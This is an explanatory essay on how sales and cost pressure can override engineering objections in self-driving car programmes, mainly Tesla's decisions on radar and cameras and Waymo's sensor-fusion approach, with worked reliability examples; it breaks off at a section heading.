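# Sales pressure and engineering judgement in AI products: disputes over launch dates and sensors, and the records they leave

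## What does it mean for sales pressure to override engineering judgement?

In late 2014 Tesla began fitting its Model S with radar for Autopilot, a system that could steer and brake on the highway. Elon Musk, the chief executive, disliked how the radar looked in its open hole at the front of the car and told his engineers to install a rubber seal. Some employees warned that the seal could trap snow and ice and stop the radar working. Tesla went ahead without testing the design in winter weather, and fixed the problem after customers complained that their radar had stopped working in the cold. Two people who worked on the project gave this account to the New York Times for a December 2021 investigation, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. Musk did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

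Companies that build self-driving cars and AI models have had many disputes of this sort. They begin with an engineering objection, which is a specific statement by someone with relevant technical knowledge that a product or change is unsafe or not ready. Commercial pressure here means any push on a technical decision from sales, cost, revenue, funding, competition or a promised date, so sales pressure is one form of it. An override is a decision, made for a commercial reason, that goes against an engineering objection the decision-maker knew of. Many stories that sound like overrides don't meet every part of this definition.

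### The cars and the agencies that watch them

Most of the well-documented cases concern cars, where two different products have confusingly similar names. A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped district in good weather, though test versions may carry a human operator whose job is to step in. Engineers grade both on a scale from the standards body SAE International. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts driver assistance at Levels 0 to 2 and automated driving at Levels 3 to 5.

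Autopilot is driver assistance, while the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, use automated driving. By early 2026 the public could ride in them in ten US cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Private buyers can get little beyond driver assistance, though the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists a few Level 3 models, which drive themselves in limited conditions and then hand control back to the driver.

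The distinction between driver assistance and driverless cars matters in safety disputes because who is supposed to catch a mistake depends on it. Tesla has consistently said that drivers must stay alert and take over if Autopilot malfunctions. A company can give that answer to an engineer who thinks a sensor is too weak only if there is someone at the wheel.

Both products sense the road with some mix of cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras are small and cheap and can read signs and lane markings, but they struggle in glare and heavy rain. Radar measures distance by timing reflected radio waves. It copes better with bad weather, but its picture is coarse. Lidar does the same with laser light, which gives a detailed three-dimensional picture but costs more. Waymo combines the readings of all three, a technique called sensor fusion. Tesla leaves out lidar, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*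 (2026) gives the company's reasoning, which is that a camera-based system trained on enough real driving can match sensor fusion at a fraction of the hardware cost. In 2021 Tesla also began to drop radar from new cars.

When one of these cars crashes, two federal agencies may investigate. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and makes recommendations. It cannot regulate or fine anyone, it does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Whether a recommendation is carried out depends on whoever receives it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board urged the government to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems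 and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page from April 2026, still listed both recommendations as open, with an "unacceptable response".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, received those requests. It can set safety standards, demand documents from manufacturers, fine them and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required them to report certain crashes in which an automated feature was running within 30 seconds of the impact. But it wrote most of its standards for cars with human drivers. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, and the Office of Management and Budget's official agenda describes a first step, a request for public comment on how to assess them.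 For now, the company that built an automated car largely decides whether it is ready, subject to any state requirements.

### Who decides on a release

Several groups inside a company share the decision. Engineers are responsible for what the system can do and where it fails. A safety team, if there is one, is responsible for assessing the risk independently of the people who built the system. Product managers choose which features to release and when, while sales and marketing are responsible for revenue and for what the company tells customers. The chief executive is responsible for balancing all of these concerns, and the board of directors is responsible for supervising the chief executive.

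Waymo has published an unusually full account of how it approves releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, cybersecurity and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Each method of evaluation has an owner, who writes a report on the version up for approval. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release, and can attach conditions such as a cap on mileage, a slower rollout, or fewer miles in a city with weather the cars have driven in less. The company fixes its targets before each evaluation starts, which makes it harder to loosen them quietly once the results are in. The paper gives no figures for those targets, so an outsider can't tell from it how strict they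 are.

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time of the Tempe crash. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Anyone there with an objection would have had to take it to the person responsible for keeping the test cars on the road.

### How a promise becomes a technical constraint

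Commercial pressure often comes from a promise that leaves engineers with fewer options, and seldom from an order to ignore a danger.

Sales pressure overrides engineering judgement most plainly through an announced launch date. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes "permanent rush cultures" in which teams make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. Adding programmers rarely helps, because it often slows a software project down. Testing comes near the end, so it is the easiest thing left to shorten. The same paper gives Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of business pressure on safety work. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence for the airliner.

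A price target affects which parts go into a car. Four people from the Autopilot team told the New York Times that Musk questioned whether radar was worth the trouble and expense of buying it from other firms and integrating it. Once a car has to sell at a given price, engineers work out what they can do with the sensors they have instead of choosing the ones they would like.

Selling a feature before it exists ties engineers to hardware already on the road. In October 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla carried all the hardware needed for "full self driving". The announcement surprised the engineering team, according to two people who worked on the project. After such a statement, engineers have to make the software work on those cars, or the company has to replace parts in them. This constraint can last for years. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Self-driving & robotaxis*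 relayed a report that Musk had told shareholders of a hardware bug in HW3, the chip in about four million Teslas. The bug leaves the chip with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, instead of the planned third or so.

Demonstrations for investors, executives or the public take engineers away from other work and can tempt them to tune the product for the demonstration. Before Tesla introduced the second version of Autopilot, most of the team stopped its normal work to make a promotional video. In the video, the car followed a route that special software had mapped in advance. A planned demonstration is also part of the dispute over why Uber's test car did not brake in Tempe.

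Sales pressure can override engineering judgement without anyone refusing anything. An engineer who knows the launch date will not move may never write down their objection.

### The five elements of an override

A claim that a company overrode its engineers has five parts:

1. Someone with relevant technical knowledge made a specific objection.
2. They made it before the decision.
3. Whoever took the decision knew of it.
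4. The decision-maker refused it, openly or by going ahead regardless.
5. The reason for refusing was commercial.

An objection such as "the seal could trap ice" is specific because a test could prove it wrong, whereas "we are moving too fast" is too vague to test, even if the speaker means it sincerely. The timing matters because almost everybody remembers having had doubts once a product has failed. A contemporaneous record, a document made at the time of the decision and before anyone knew its outcome, is therefore worth more than a later interview. The last element, motive, is usually the hardest to establish because a decision can have several motives. Using only cameras is cheaper, but Musk also argued, apparently in earnest, that people drive with two eyes and so a car should be able to.

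The rubber seal case does not meet this test. Tesla went ahead despite a specific and timely warning, but the published account does not establish that the warning reached Musk himself, and it gives his taste as the reason for the decision. It would be a stretch to count his taste as sales pressure on the grounds that good looks sell cars.

A meeting in mid-2015 comes closer. Hal Ockerse, an engineering manager at Tesla, proposed a chip and other hardware to monitor Autopilot's physical components and take over if some of them failed. Musk rejected the idea in person because it would slow the project, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting. So the decision-maker knew about the proposal and gave speed as his reason for rejecting it. The case is weakest on the first element, because Ockerse is reported to have proposed extra hardware, but nobody quotes him as saying that the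 system would be unsafe without it.

The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports a 2026 lawsuit by Javier Medrano, whom Tesla had fired as a manager of its test fleet. He alleges that he alone supervised 38 vehicle operators when Tesla's own baseline was 15 per manager, and that when he asked for help, the personnel department told him to put his phone on Do Not Disturb. The numbers make his objection very specific, but the case for an override is otherwise weak. The complaint is one side's account, and he would still have to show that the people who set the staffing knew what he had told personnel and refused him help in order to expand faster.

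### Three things that look like an override

A dispute may simply be a disagreement among engineers. Some of Tesla's own engineers backed the camera-only approach, arguing that radar was not always accurate and that its data were hard to reconcile with the cameras'. Uber likewise gave a technical reason for suppressing its test cars' emergency braking for one second, saying it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. A manager who sides with one group of engineers against another has made a technical choice, possibly a bad one. Calling that choice an override requires evidence that cost or a deadline decided the matter and that the technical argument was a pretext.

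A company may also accept a risk openly. It agrees that the danger is real, reduces it, and has someone with authority sign for what remains, which engineers call residual risk. Favarò and colleagues explain that at Waymo, any individual risk that stays above "very low" after such measures becomes an "Escalated Issue", which needs review and approval and which the company tracks against a deadline. The engineer who raised the risk has then had an answer. But a signed acceptance is still an override if the signatory took the risk only to meet the launch date.

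Sometimes an objection never reaches the top because a supervisor softens it or it sits in a bug tracker that no executive opens. A chief executive who then approves the release has not overridden anyone, though he may well be accountable for running a company in which warnings get lost. If a middle manager heard the objection and made the decision himself, the five elements apply to him.

### Why managers may rightly overrule engineers

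Under this definition, a company is not always wrong to reject an engineer's objection. ISO Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, accepts that "some level of risk is inherent in products or systems" (quoted in *Risk Management Core*, 2023). *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk rather than of all risk. If any engineer's objection could stop a release, no car would ever be released, so somebody has to decide which risks are reasonable, and that person needs to know about more than engineering.

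Engineers also disagree, and often cannot quantify their concerns. In the best-known case, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying because rubber seals might fail in the cold. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund reversed the advice. Mason later testified that the engineers were not unanimous and that nobody could calculate the cold's effect on the seals, so the decision required judgement. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, remembered Mason asking whether he himself was the only one who wanted to fly.

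If Mason was right about the disagreement, a manager did have to make a judgement. But he and Lund asked the wrong question. Lund testified that the company had always had to show that a rocket was ready, and that on this night it found itself trying to prove that the rocket would not work. It could not prove this, so the launch went ahead. Managers can make the final decision without shifting the burden of proof in this way.

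The argument that makers of self-driving cars press hardest is that delaying a launch leads to deaths and injuries their cars could prevent. An estimated 39,345 people died on US roads in 2024. The Congressional Research Service cites industry reviews that found highly automated cars had 85% fewer crashes with injuries and 57% fewer police-recorded crashes over roughly seven million miles. If those figures held everywhere, each extra month of testing would mean more people hurt. But the figures come from a few restricted areas, and each software update changes the system they measure. More importantly, the argument works only if the system is already safer than the drivers it would replace, and an engineer who objects to a release often denies that it is.

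The more cautious choice is not always the safer one, even for a regulator. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its rule on automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and the extra time would allow thorough testing. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it would further endanger everyone on the road.

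## When is removing a sensor sound engineering, and when is it only cheaper?

Waymo and Tesla have both removed sensors from their cars. *Waymo*, an unofficial guide to the company's technology, lists 13 cameras and four lidars on the sixth-generation vehicle, down from 29 cameras and five lidars on the fifth. Both generations have six radars. Tesla removed radar and then, in 2022, ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. Waymo still uses cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras.

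Removing a sensor saves money whether or not the decision is sound, so the saving doesn't show that the engineering was bad. The removal is sound if the company has measured which hazards the sensor was catching and has another way to deal with them, such as better software or a rule that the car slows down in fog. It is merely cheaper if nobody measured, or if the company removed the sensor despite bad results.

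### What each sensor measures and how it fails

A camera records colour and fine detail but does not measure distance. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that software has to estimate it by comparing the views of two cameras, or successive frames from one camera as the car moves. With two cameras, the error quadruples each time the distance doubles. Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer who had two Mercedes driving themselves on highways in 1994, used successive frames. His system failed when another car cut in sharply, because it needed several frames to locate that car. Software has improved much since then, but Miller argues that a camera-only car coming over a hill still takes longer than one with lidar to locate a stopped vehicle on the other side.

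Darkness, fog, dust, and glare from low sun or oncoming headlights can all degrade a camera's image, and mud can cover the lens. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. The cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. A system has to detect that its view is impaired to slow down or hand control to the driver in time.

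Radar supplies its own radio waves, so it works in darkness, and fog and dust barely affect it. It measures an object's distance and also how fast the object is approaching or receding, using a shift in the echo's frequency called the Doppler effect. But ordinary car radar is poor at telling directions apart. If it can separate two echoes only when they are at least five degrees apart, then at 100 metres it blurs together everything across almost nine metres, which is more than two lanes. It also picks up strong echoes from bridges, overhead signs and metal plates in the road. A car that braked for all of these would be undriveable, so designers often make the software ignore echoes from stationary objects, which may include a stopped fire engine.

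Cameras and radar can miss the same truck for different reasons. In two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a white truck crossing the highway. Miller lists both crashes as evidence against relying on cameras, although Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars in those years. He reports the NTSB's finding that the vision system failed to detect the truck against a bright sky. Radar has trouble with a truck crossing at right angles because the truck has no speed of its own along the radar's line of sight, so its echo looks much like a bridge's.

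A lidar pulse that returns after a third of a microsecond has hit something 50 metres away, so the software can detect the object without recognising it. Brad Templeton, who used to work on Google's self-driving cars, said that lidar "will never fail to see a train or truck", according to CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*. That is too strong, because rain, snow and fog scatter laser light as well. Lidar also can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

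### The argument for fewer sensors

*Tesla All-In For Computer Vision* quotes an April 2021 post in which Musk asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He chose vision, which he said was much more precise. By August 2025 he was arguing that lidar and radar make a car less safe because of what he called "sensor contention".

The problem he describes is real. Suppose the radar indicates a solid object ahead while the camera shows an empty road under a bridge. If the car acts on the radar reading, it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there (engineers call this phantom braking), and the car behind may hit it. If it acts on the camera image instead, the radar has added nothing when it was needed.

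Tesla's record with phantom braking doesn't clearly show that radar was to blame. In 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas after drivers complained that their cars had slowed for no reason, typically by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. The agency found no collisions. NHTSA noted in its closing report that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, so dropping radar may at first have made things worse. Tesla then updated its software in early 2022. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the inquiry, but received 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The number of complaints depends partly on publicity, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that better software can fix much of the problem without radar.

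Each extra kind of sensor also adds work, because someone has to buy it, fit it, and keep it clean and aligned with the others. A sensor that has shifted by one degree misplaces an object 100 metres away by nearly two metres sideways, or half a lane. If a supplier runs short of sensors, production stops until more arrive.

At a Tesla event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's senior director of AI, argued that a car has to master vision whatever other sensors it carries, because roads, signs and signals are designed for eyes. He called lidar "a crutch" that gives a false sense of progress. On this view, a team that can get distances from a laser will never put enough effort into getting them from images. Cameras were also cheap enough for Tesla to put them on every car it sold and learn from what they recorded. Miller estimates that by 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of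 data from cars with Autopilot hardware, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. If more data makes better software, a cheap sensor set can be a technical advantage as well as a commercial one.

The argument that people drive with two eyes, which Musk and Karpathy have both made, is weaker support for removing sensors than it seems. Human eyes switch to separate, more sensitive cells in the dark, and drivers also use their hearing and their sense of the car's movement. People also crash a lot, so matching them is a modest goal.

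### The argument for more sensors

Engineers who favour sensor fusion reply that a car seldom has to choose between sensors, because it can weight each reading by its usual reliability. Say a camera puts the car ahead at 60 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 54 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. The standard method gives each reading a weight of one over its error squared, so the radar counts sixteen times as much as the camera. The combined estimate is about 54.4 metres, with a typical error slightly below 1 metre, which is better than either sensor alone. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, replied to Musk more generally that every channel has noise and that redundancy reduces uncertainty.

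This works when both sensors are measuring the same object and the engineers know how large the errors are. It does not help if the radar echo came from the bridge. Musk's objection is therefore strongest against a coarse radar that can't tell a bridge from a car, and he seems to have thought so too. In May 2021 he told the editor of Electrek, an electric-car news site, in a private message that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed, and did not reply when the editor pointed him to some. Electrek published the message in a hostile article, *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025).

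A second kind of sensor helps mainly because it tends to fail at different times from the first. Glare blinds a camera but doesn't affect radar. Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems to dozens of carmakers, builds its robotaxi platform around this idea. Miller describes two subsystems running in parallel, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each meant to drive the car safely on its own.

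### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A camera system misses 1 hazard in 1,000 in normal conditions and 1 in 20 in glare, and there is glare 2% of the time. Its overall miss rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198, or about 0.198%.

Out of 100,000 hazards, the camera misses 198, and 100 of those occur in the 2% of the time when there is glare. Suppose the designers add a radar that misses 1 hazard in 50, and let either sensor trigger the brakes. The radar misses hazards twenty times as often as the camera does in good light, but the car now fails only when both sensors miss. If their misses are independent, that happens at a rate of 0.00198 × 0.02, or about 4 in 100,000, which is one-fiftieth of the rate with the camera alone.

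The camera and radar probably don't fail independently, as the white trucks suggest. If the radar misses a fifth of the hazards that the camera misses, adding it reduces missed hazards only by a factor of five.

| Arrangement | Hazards missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Camera alone | 198 |
| Either sensor can brake, independent misses | 4 |
| Either sensor can brake, radar misses a fifth of what the camera misses | 40 |
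| Both sensors must agree, independent misses | 2,194 |

The last row shows the risk of combining sensors carelessly. A designer may require both sensors to agree before the car brakes in order to reduce false alarms, but the car then misses eleven times as many hazards as it did with the camera alone.

Letting either sensor brake the car increases false alarms. Suppose the camera causes one false braking every 10,000 miles and the radar causes five. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from about one false braking a year to about seven. If the car also meets a hazard every 1,000 miles, and the two sensors miss hazards independently, the radar catches one that the camera missed about every 515,000 miles. Over that distance, the radar brakes falsely about 260 times. It is therefore worth having, on safety grounds, if a missed hazard does more than about 260 times the harm of a false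 braking. With the less independent radar, the figure rises only to about 320, because that radar still catches 158 of the camera's 198 misses.

This calculation depends on whether a driver is watching the road. In a driver assistance system, an attentive driver catches many of the hazards that the sensors miss, and can press the accelerator when the car brakes for no reason, as most of the people who complained to NHTSA did. Without a driver, a missed hazard is much more likely to cause a crash. So a company could reasonably leave radar out of a driver assistance system but need it in a robotaxi. Leaving radar out of the assistance system is harder to defend if the company also tells buyers that the car will one day drive itself with its current sensors.

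### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the same distinction, without mentioning Tesla, in a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator in August 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him conceding that more sensors add complexity, that humans can drive with just their eyes, and that cameras are "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver assistance product. But he said that for a car that must drive itself far better than a person, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early".

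The invented camera shows how that could happen. Even if its engineers made it perfect in normal light, it would still miss 100 hazards in 100,000 because of glare, and more training on ordinary roads would not reduce that number. Dolgov added that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times the effort of the last. A company that extrapolates from its quick early progress may discover the plateau very late.

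Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes cases the CEO presented. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Another Waymo car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not clear, and used its remaining sensors to return to the depot. These cases show convincingly that cameras can fail where lidar doesn't, but Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often such failures happen.

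Later that month, Waymo made a somewhat more systematic argument in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gave an interview alongside it. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo found while training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is the right sort of experiment, but neither the article nor Waymo's post gives figures. A company that has spent more than 15 years designing around three kinds of sensor would expect to do badly without one, so the result can't establish how good a system might be after a decade of work on cameras alone. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would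 favour Waymo because of its head start.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, told a conference in January 2026 that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", and that cameras have enough information, according to Finviz. If he is right, the plateau is not fixed, since software can recover much of what seems lost when a camera is dazzled. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had done something like this with "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When NHTSA wrote up its findings in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, a separate update meant to help FSD detect a degraded view might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it would probably not have changed the other six.

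Cars with more sensors still need to stop sometimes. Miller describes a Waymo robotaxi that met dense fog in San Francisco, found a place to pull over and suspended the trip. The extra sensors let it stop safely, which is important when nobody is at the wheel.

### What lidar costs

Cost was a serious engineering constraint when Tesla made its choice. In October 2016 a lidar cost about $8,000, according to Reuters' *Tesla, Rivals Joust Over How to Put Self-Driving Cars on the Road* (2016), and Tesla charged $8,000 for its entire self-driving system. Three years later, by Miller's estimate, a Waymo car may have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, and a Tesla perhaps $2,000. No carmaker could have put Waymo's equipment into a family car at that price.

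Lidar prices have since fallen sharply. Miller reports that an early Velodyne lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and that the company's automotive models cost around $500 at production volumes in 2020. He also cites industry projections that a full set of sensors with several lidars might add $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030. The robotaxi companies keep their current costs confidential. Dolgov has said only that each of Waymo's six hardware generations cut the price drastically, and that anyone who bets against lidar because of today's price is relying on a number with "a fairly short shelf life".

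Lidar may already be far cheaper in China. The motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, gives a price of around a thousand yuan, or roughly $140, and reports that carmakers have started fitting lidar to cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan. It names Huawei, Hesai and RoboSense as makers of new high-resolution models. The column carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so a manufacturer or a market survey would need to confirm the price. The sensors on these cars are also meant to assist a driver, and a single one would not be enough for a robotaxi.

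If the price is anywhere near that, cost is no longer much of a reason to leave lidar out of a new car, though it was a good one in 2016. Anyone judging an old decision has to use the prices of the time, but today's prices apply if the company is still sticking to it.

### What fleet crash rates can show

Comparing the two fleets' crash records seems the obvious way to settle the question. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same 220 million miles. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car.

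Waymo's figure is good evidence that its whole system works on the roads where it operates, but we can't tell from it how much lidar contributes. Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate software layer that checks every planned manoeuvre, and it chooses its own service area. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also had lidar and radar but still suspended operations. According to Fortune, Thirumalai himself said in 2025 that nobody can statistically compare Waymo's system with another because comparable safety metrics don't exist.

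Human supervision distorts the comparison further. Tesla reports about 2.9 million miles between major collisions for cars using FSD, against 505,000 for the average US driver. But a person was ready to take over in those cars, so the figure measures the person and the software together. Human drivers also never report many of their minor bumps, which makes any robotaxi that has to report them look worse. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led it to under-report crashes in poor visibility, which would make its cars look safer than they are.

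Miller calls the first month of Tesla's Austin robotaxi service "catastrophic" because the cars had three crashes in about 7,000 miles. He treats this as driving without a human backup, although he says elsewhere in the essay that safety monitors were on board. Three crashes are also too few to establish a crash rate, since by the usual statistical test they are compatible with anything from one crash every 800 miles to one every 11,000.

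A record with no major collisions would be weak evidence of safety. By mid-2026 Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles with nobody supervising in the car. An average human driver has one major collision every 505,000 miles, and so would have nearly an even chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

A fairer test would compare the same model of car, in the same weather, with and without the sensor. Tesla had the cars to run this test in 2021, when it was building both kinds. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for any validation work in poor visibility from before or after the switch to cameras, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. It also asks how far away the system can detect an object in fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

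## Did Tesla overrule its engineers when it removed radar?

Tesla fitted radar to its cars for about six and a half years, and Musk changed his mind about it at least twice in that time. Former employees have described an effort to stop him from removing it in 2021. The best evidence of what Tesla knew then is probably still in the company's files, and NHTSA has asked for some of it.

### From radar to cameras alone

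In a 2021 New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, three people who worked on Autopilot said Musk wanted it to eventually drive from door to door using only cameras. The team kept developing the system with radar anyway. It planned to put more radars on each car and looked into lidar.

In May 2016 a Tesla owner named Joshua Brown died in the first of the two Florida crashes with white trucks. When the newspaper investigated, Tesla had still not publicly explained why the car's radar didn't prevent the crash. In September 2016 the company announced software that made radar a primary sensor, so a car could brake on a radar reading without confirmation from the camera. A month later it hired Duc Vu, a radar expert from the parts supplier Delphi, and began building its own radar. It is unclear whether Brown's death prompted any of these changes.

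Vu left after 16 months. Three engineers said he had fallen out with another executive over a new wiring system, so his departure may not have been about radar. Other members of the radar team left in the following weeks and months, and Tesla then reclassified the project as research rather than a product in development.

In May 2021 Musk announced on Twitter that new cars would no longer have radar. He said Tesla had tested the effect on safety, but gave no details. Tesla soon began disabling the radar in cars it had already sold, and in 2022 it removed the ultrasonic sensors too.

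Tesla then partly reversed itself. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* cites earlier reports that by 2023 new cars with Tesla's latest computer, Hardware 4, had a high-resolution radar. FSD does not seem to use it, since NHTSA described FSD in March 2026 as relying exclusively on cameras.

### What former employees told the newspapers

The New York Times interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot over the previous decade. All asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Eight former Autopilot engineers said Musk's comparison of cameras to human eyes was deeply flawed, though some said they had colleagues who agreed with him. Three people said some engineers backed the camera-only approach on technical grounds. The team moved closer to Musk's view over time, which could mean that he persuaded people or that the doubters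 stopped arguing.

The eight engineers criticised an analogy, and someone could find it silly and still believe that cameras are good enough. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive of Mobileye, a former Tesla supplier, told the newspaper that a camera-only self-driving car could ultimately work, although it might need other sensors in the short term. But according to the article, many Tesla engineers did question whether cameras were safe enough without other sensors, and some people at the company argued for adding radar and other devices that worked better in heavy rain, snow and bright sunshine. The article doesn't say when they raised these safety objections or whether they raised them with Musk.

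Its two most detailed stories come from years before the removal. The rubber seal that could trap ice threatened a radar that Tesla was keeping. The backup hardware that Hal Ockerse proposed in 2015 would have monitored Autopilot's physical components, so it had little to do with the choice of sensors. Musk, already angry because Autopilot had malfunctioned on his drive that morning, berated Ockerse for the suggestion, and Ockerse soon left the company. Neither story is evidence of what anybody told Musk about removing radar, though they make it easier to believe that he would dismiss a warning in 2021. Anyone who watched him berate Ockerse also had a reason to keep quiet later.

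The evidence comes from the Washington Post's *How Elon Musk knocked Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' off course* (March 2023). By its account, Musk was determined to cut the cost of self-driving technology while the supply chain was breaking down, and he singled out the radar for removal. He argued that the cars' eight cameras should be enough. Some engineers "were aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to talk him out of it. The danger was that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras and cause basic perception errors, which could lead to crashes. In a passage that InsideEVs quotes, the newspaper reports that Musk "was unconvinced and overruled his engineers."

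This account is much more useful than a general complaint about safety. Tesla could have tested the claim about rain and sunlight by driving cars with and without radar in both. The call to a former executive is also an odd detail to invent, and that person could confirm or deny it. But the sources are anonymous former employees, recalling a decision that had become notorious in the two years since. The Post says they knew of Musk's reaction, but not who raised the matter with him or in what words. It is also unclear how many engineers objected, since the Post says only "some" while InsideEVs says "a significant number".

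The Post also reports that crashes and near misses increased after Tesla disabled the radars, citing interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. Test drivers are well placed to notice when a car gets worse at something, but they can't easily tell whether the whole fleet crashed more often per mile, because Tesla was selling more cars and giving FSD to more drivers at the same time.

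### Musk's reasons

Musk gave a technical reason for removing radar at the time. In private messages from May 2021, he told Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He meant that the radar then in Tesla's cars added more error than useful information, and he predicted that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with that radar.

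Lambert published more of the exchange in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Musk wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be safer, but that no such radar existed, and he took the opposite view of the radar Tesla was removing. Lambert's summary, that Musk privately admitted radar with vision is safer, therefore covers only half of what Musk wrote. Lambert is more convincing when he points out that high-resolution radars have since become common, so this part of Musk's argument no longer holds.

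The messages are the closest thing published to a record of Musk's thinking at the time. They show that he didn't make up the technical argument after the crashes, but it may not have been his main reason. He was defending a controversial decision to a journalist and had little incentive to mention cost.

Tesla's decision to disable the radar in older cars supports him to some extent. Unlike leaving radar out of a new car, disabling one that a customer has already paid for saves nothing on parts, and a company that believed its radar was making the cars worse would want to switch it off everywhere. Another possible explanation is that Tesla did not want to pay engineers to maintain separate versions of the software for cars with and without radar.

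The evidence for a cost motive is also fairly good. The Post's account fits the doubts Musk had already expressed to the Autopilot team about the expense of radar. Both motives may have been real. A parts shortage could have made him keen to drop a component, and he could have chosen the radar because he thought little of it. To call cost the reason, one would need to know whether Tesla would have kept the radar if it had been free and easy to get.

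### The crashes in poor visibility

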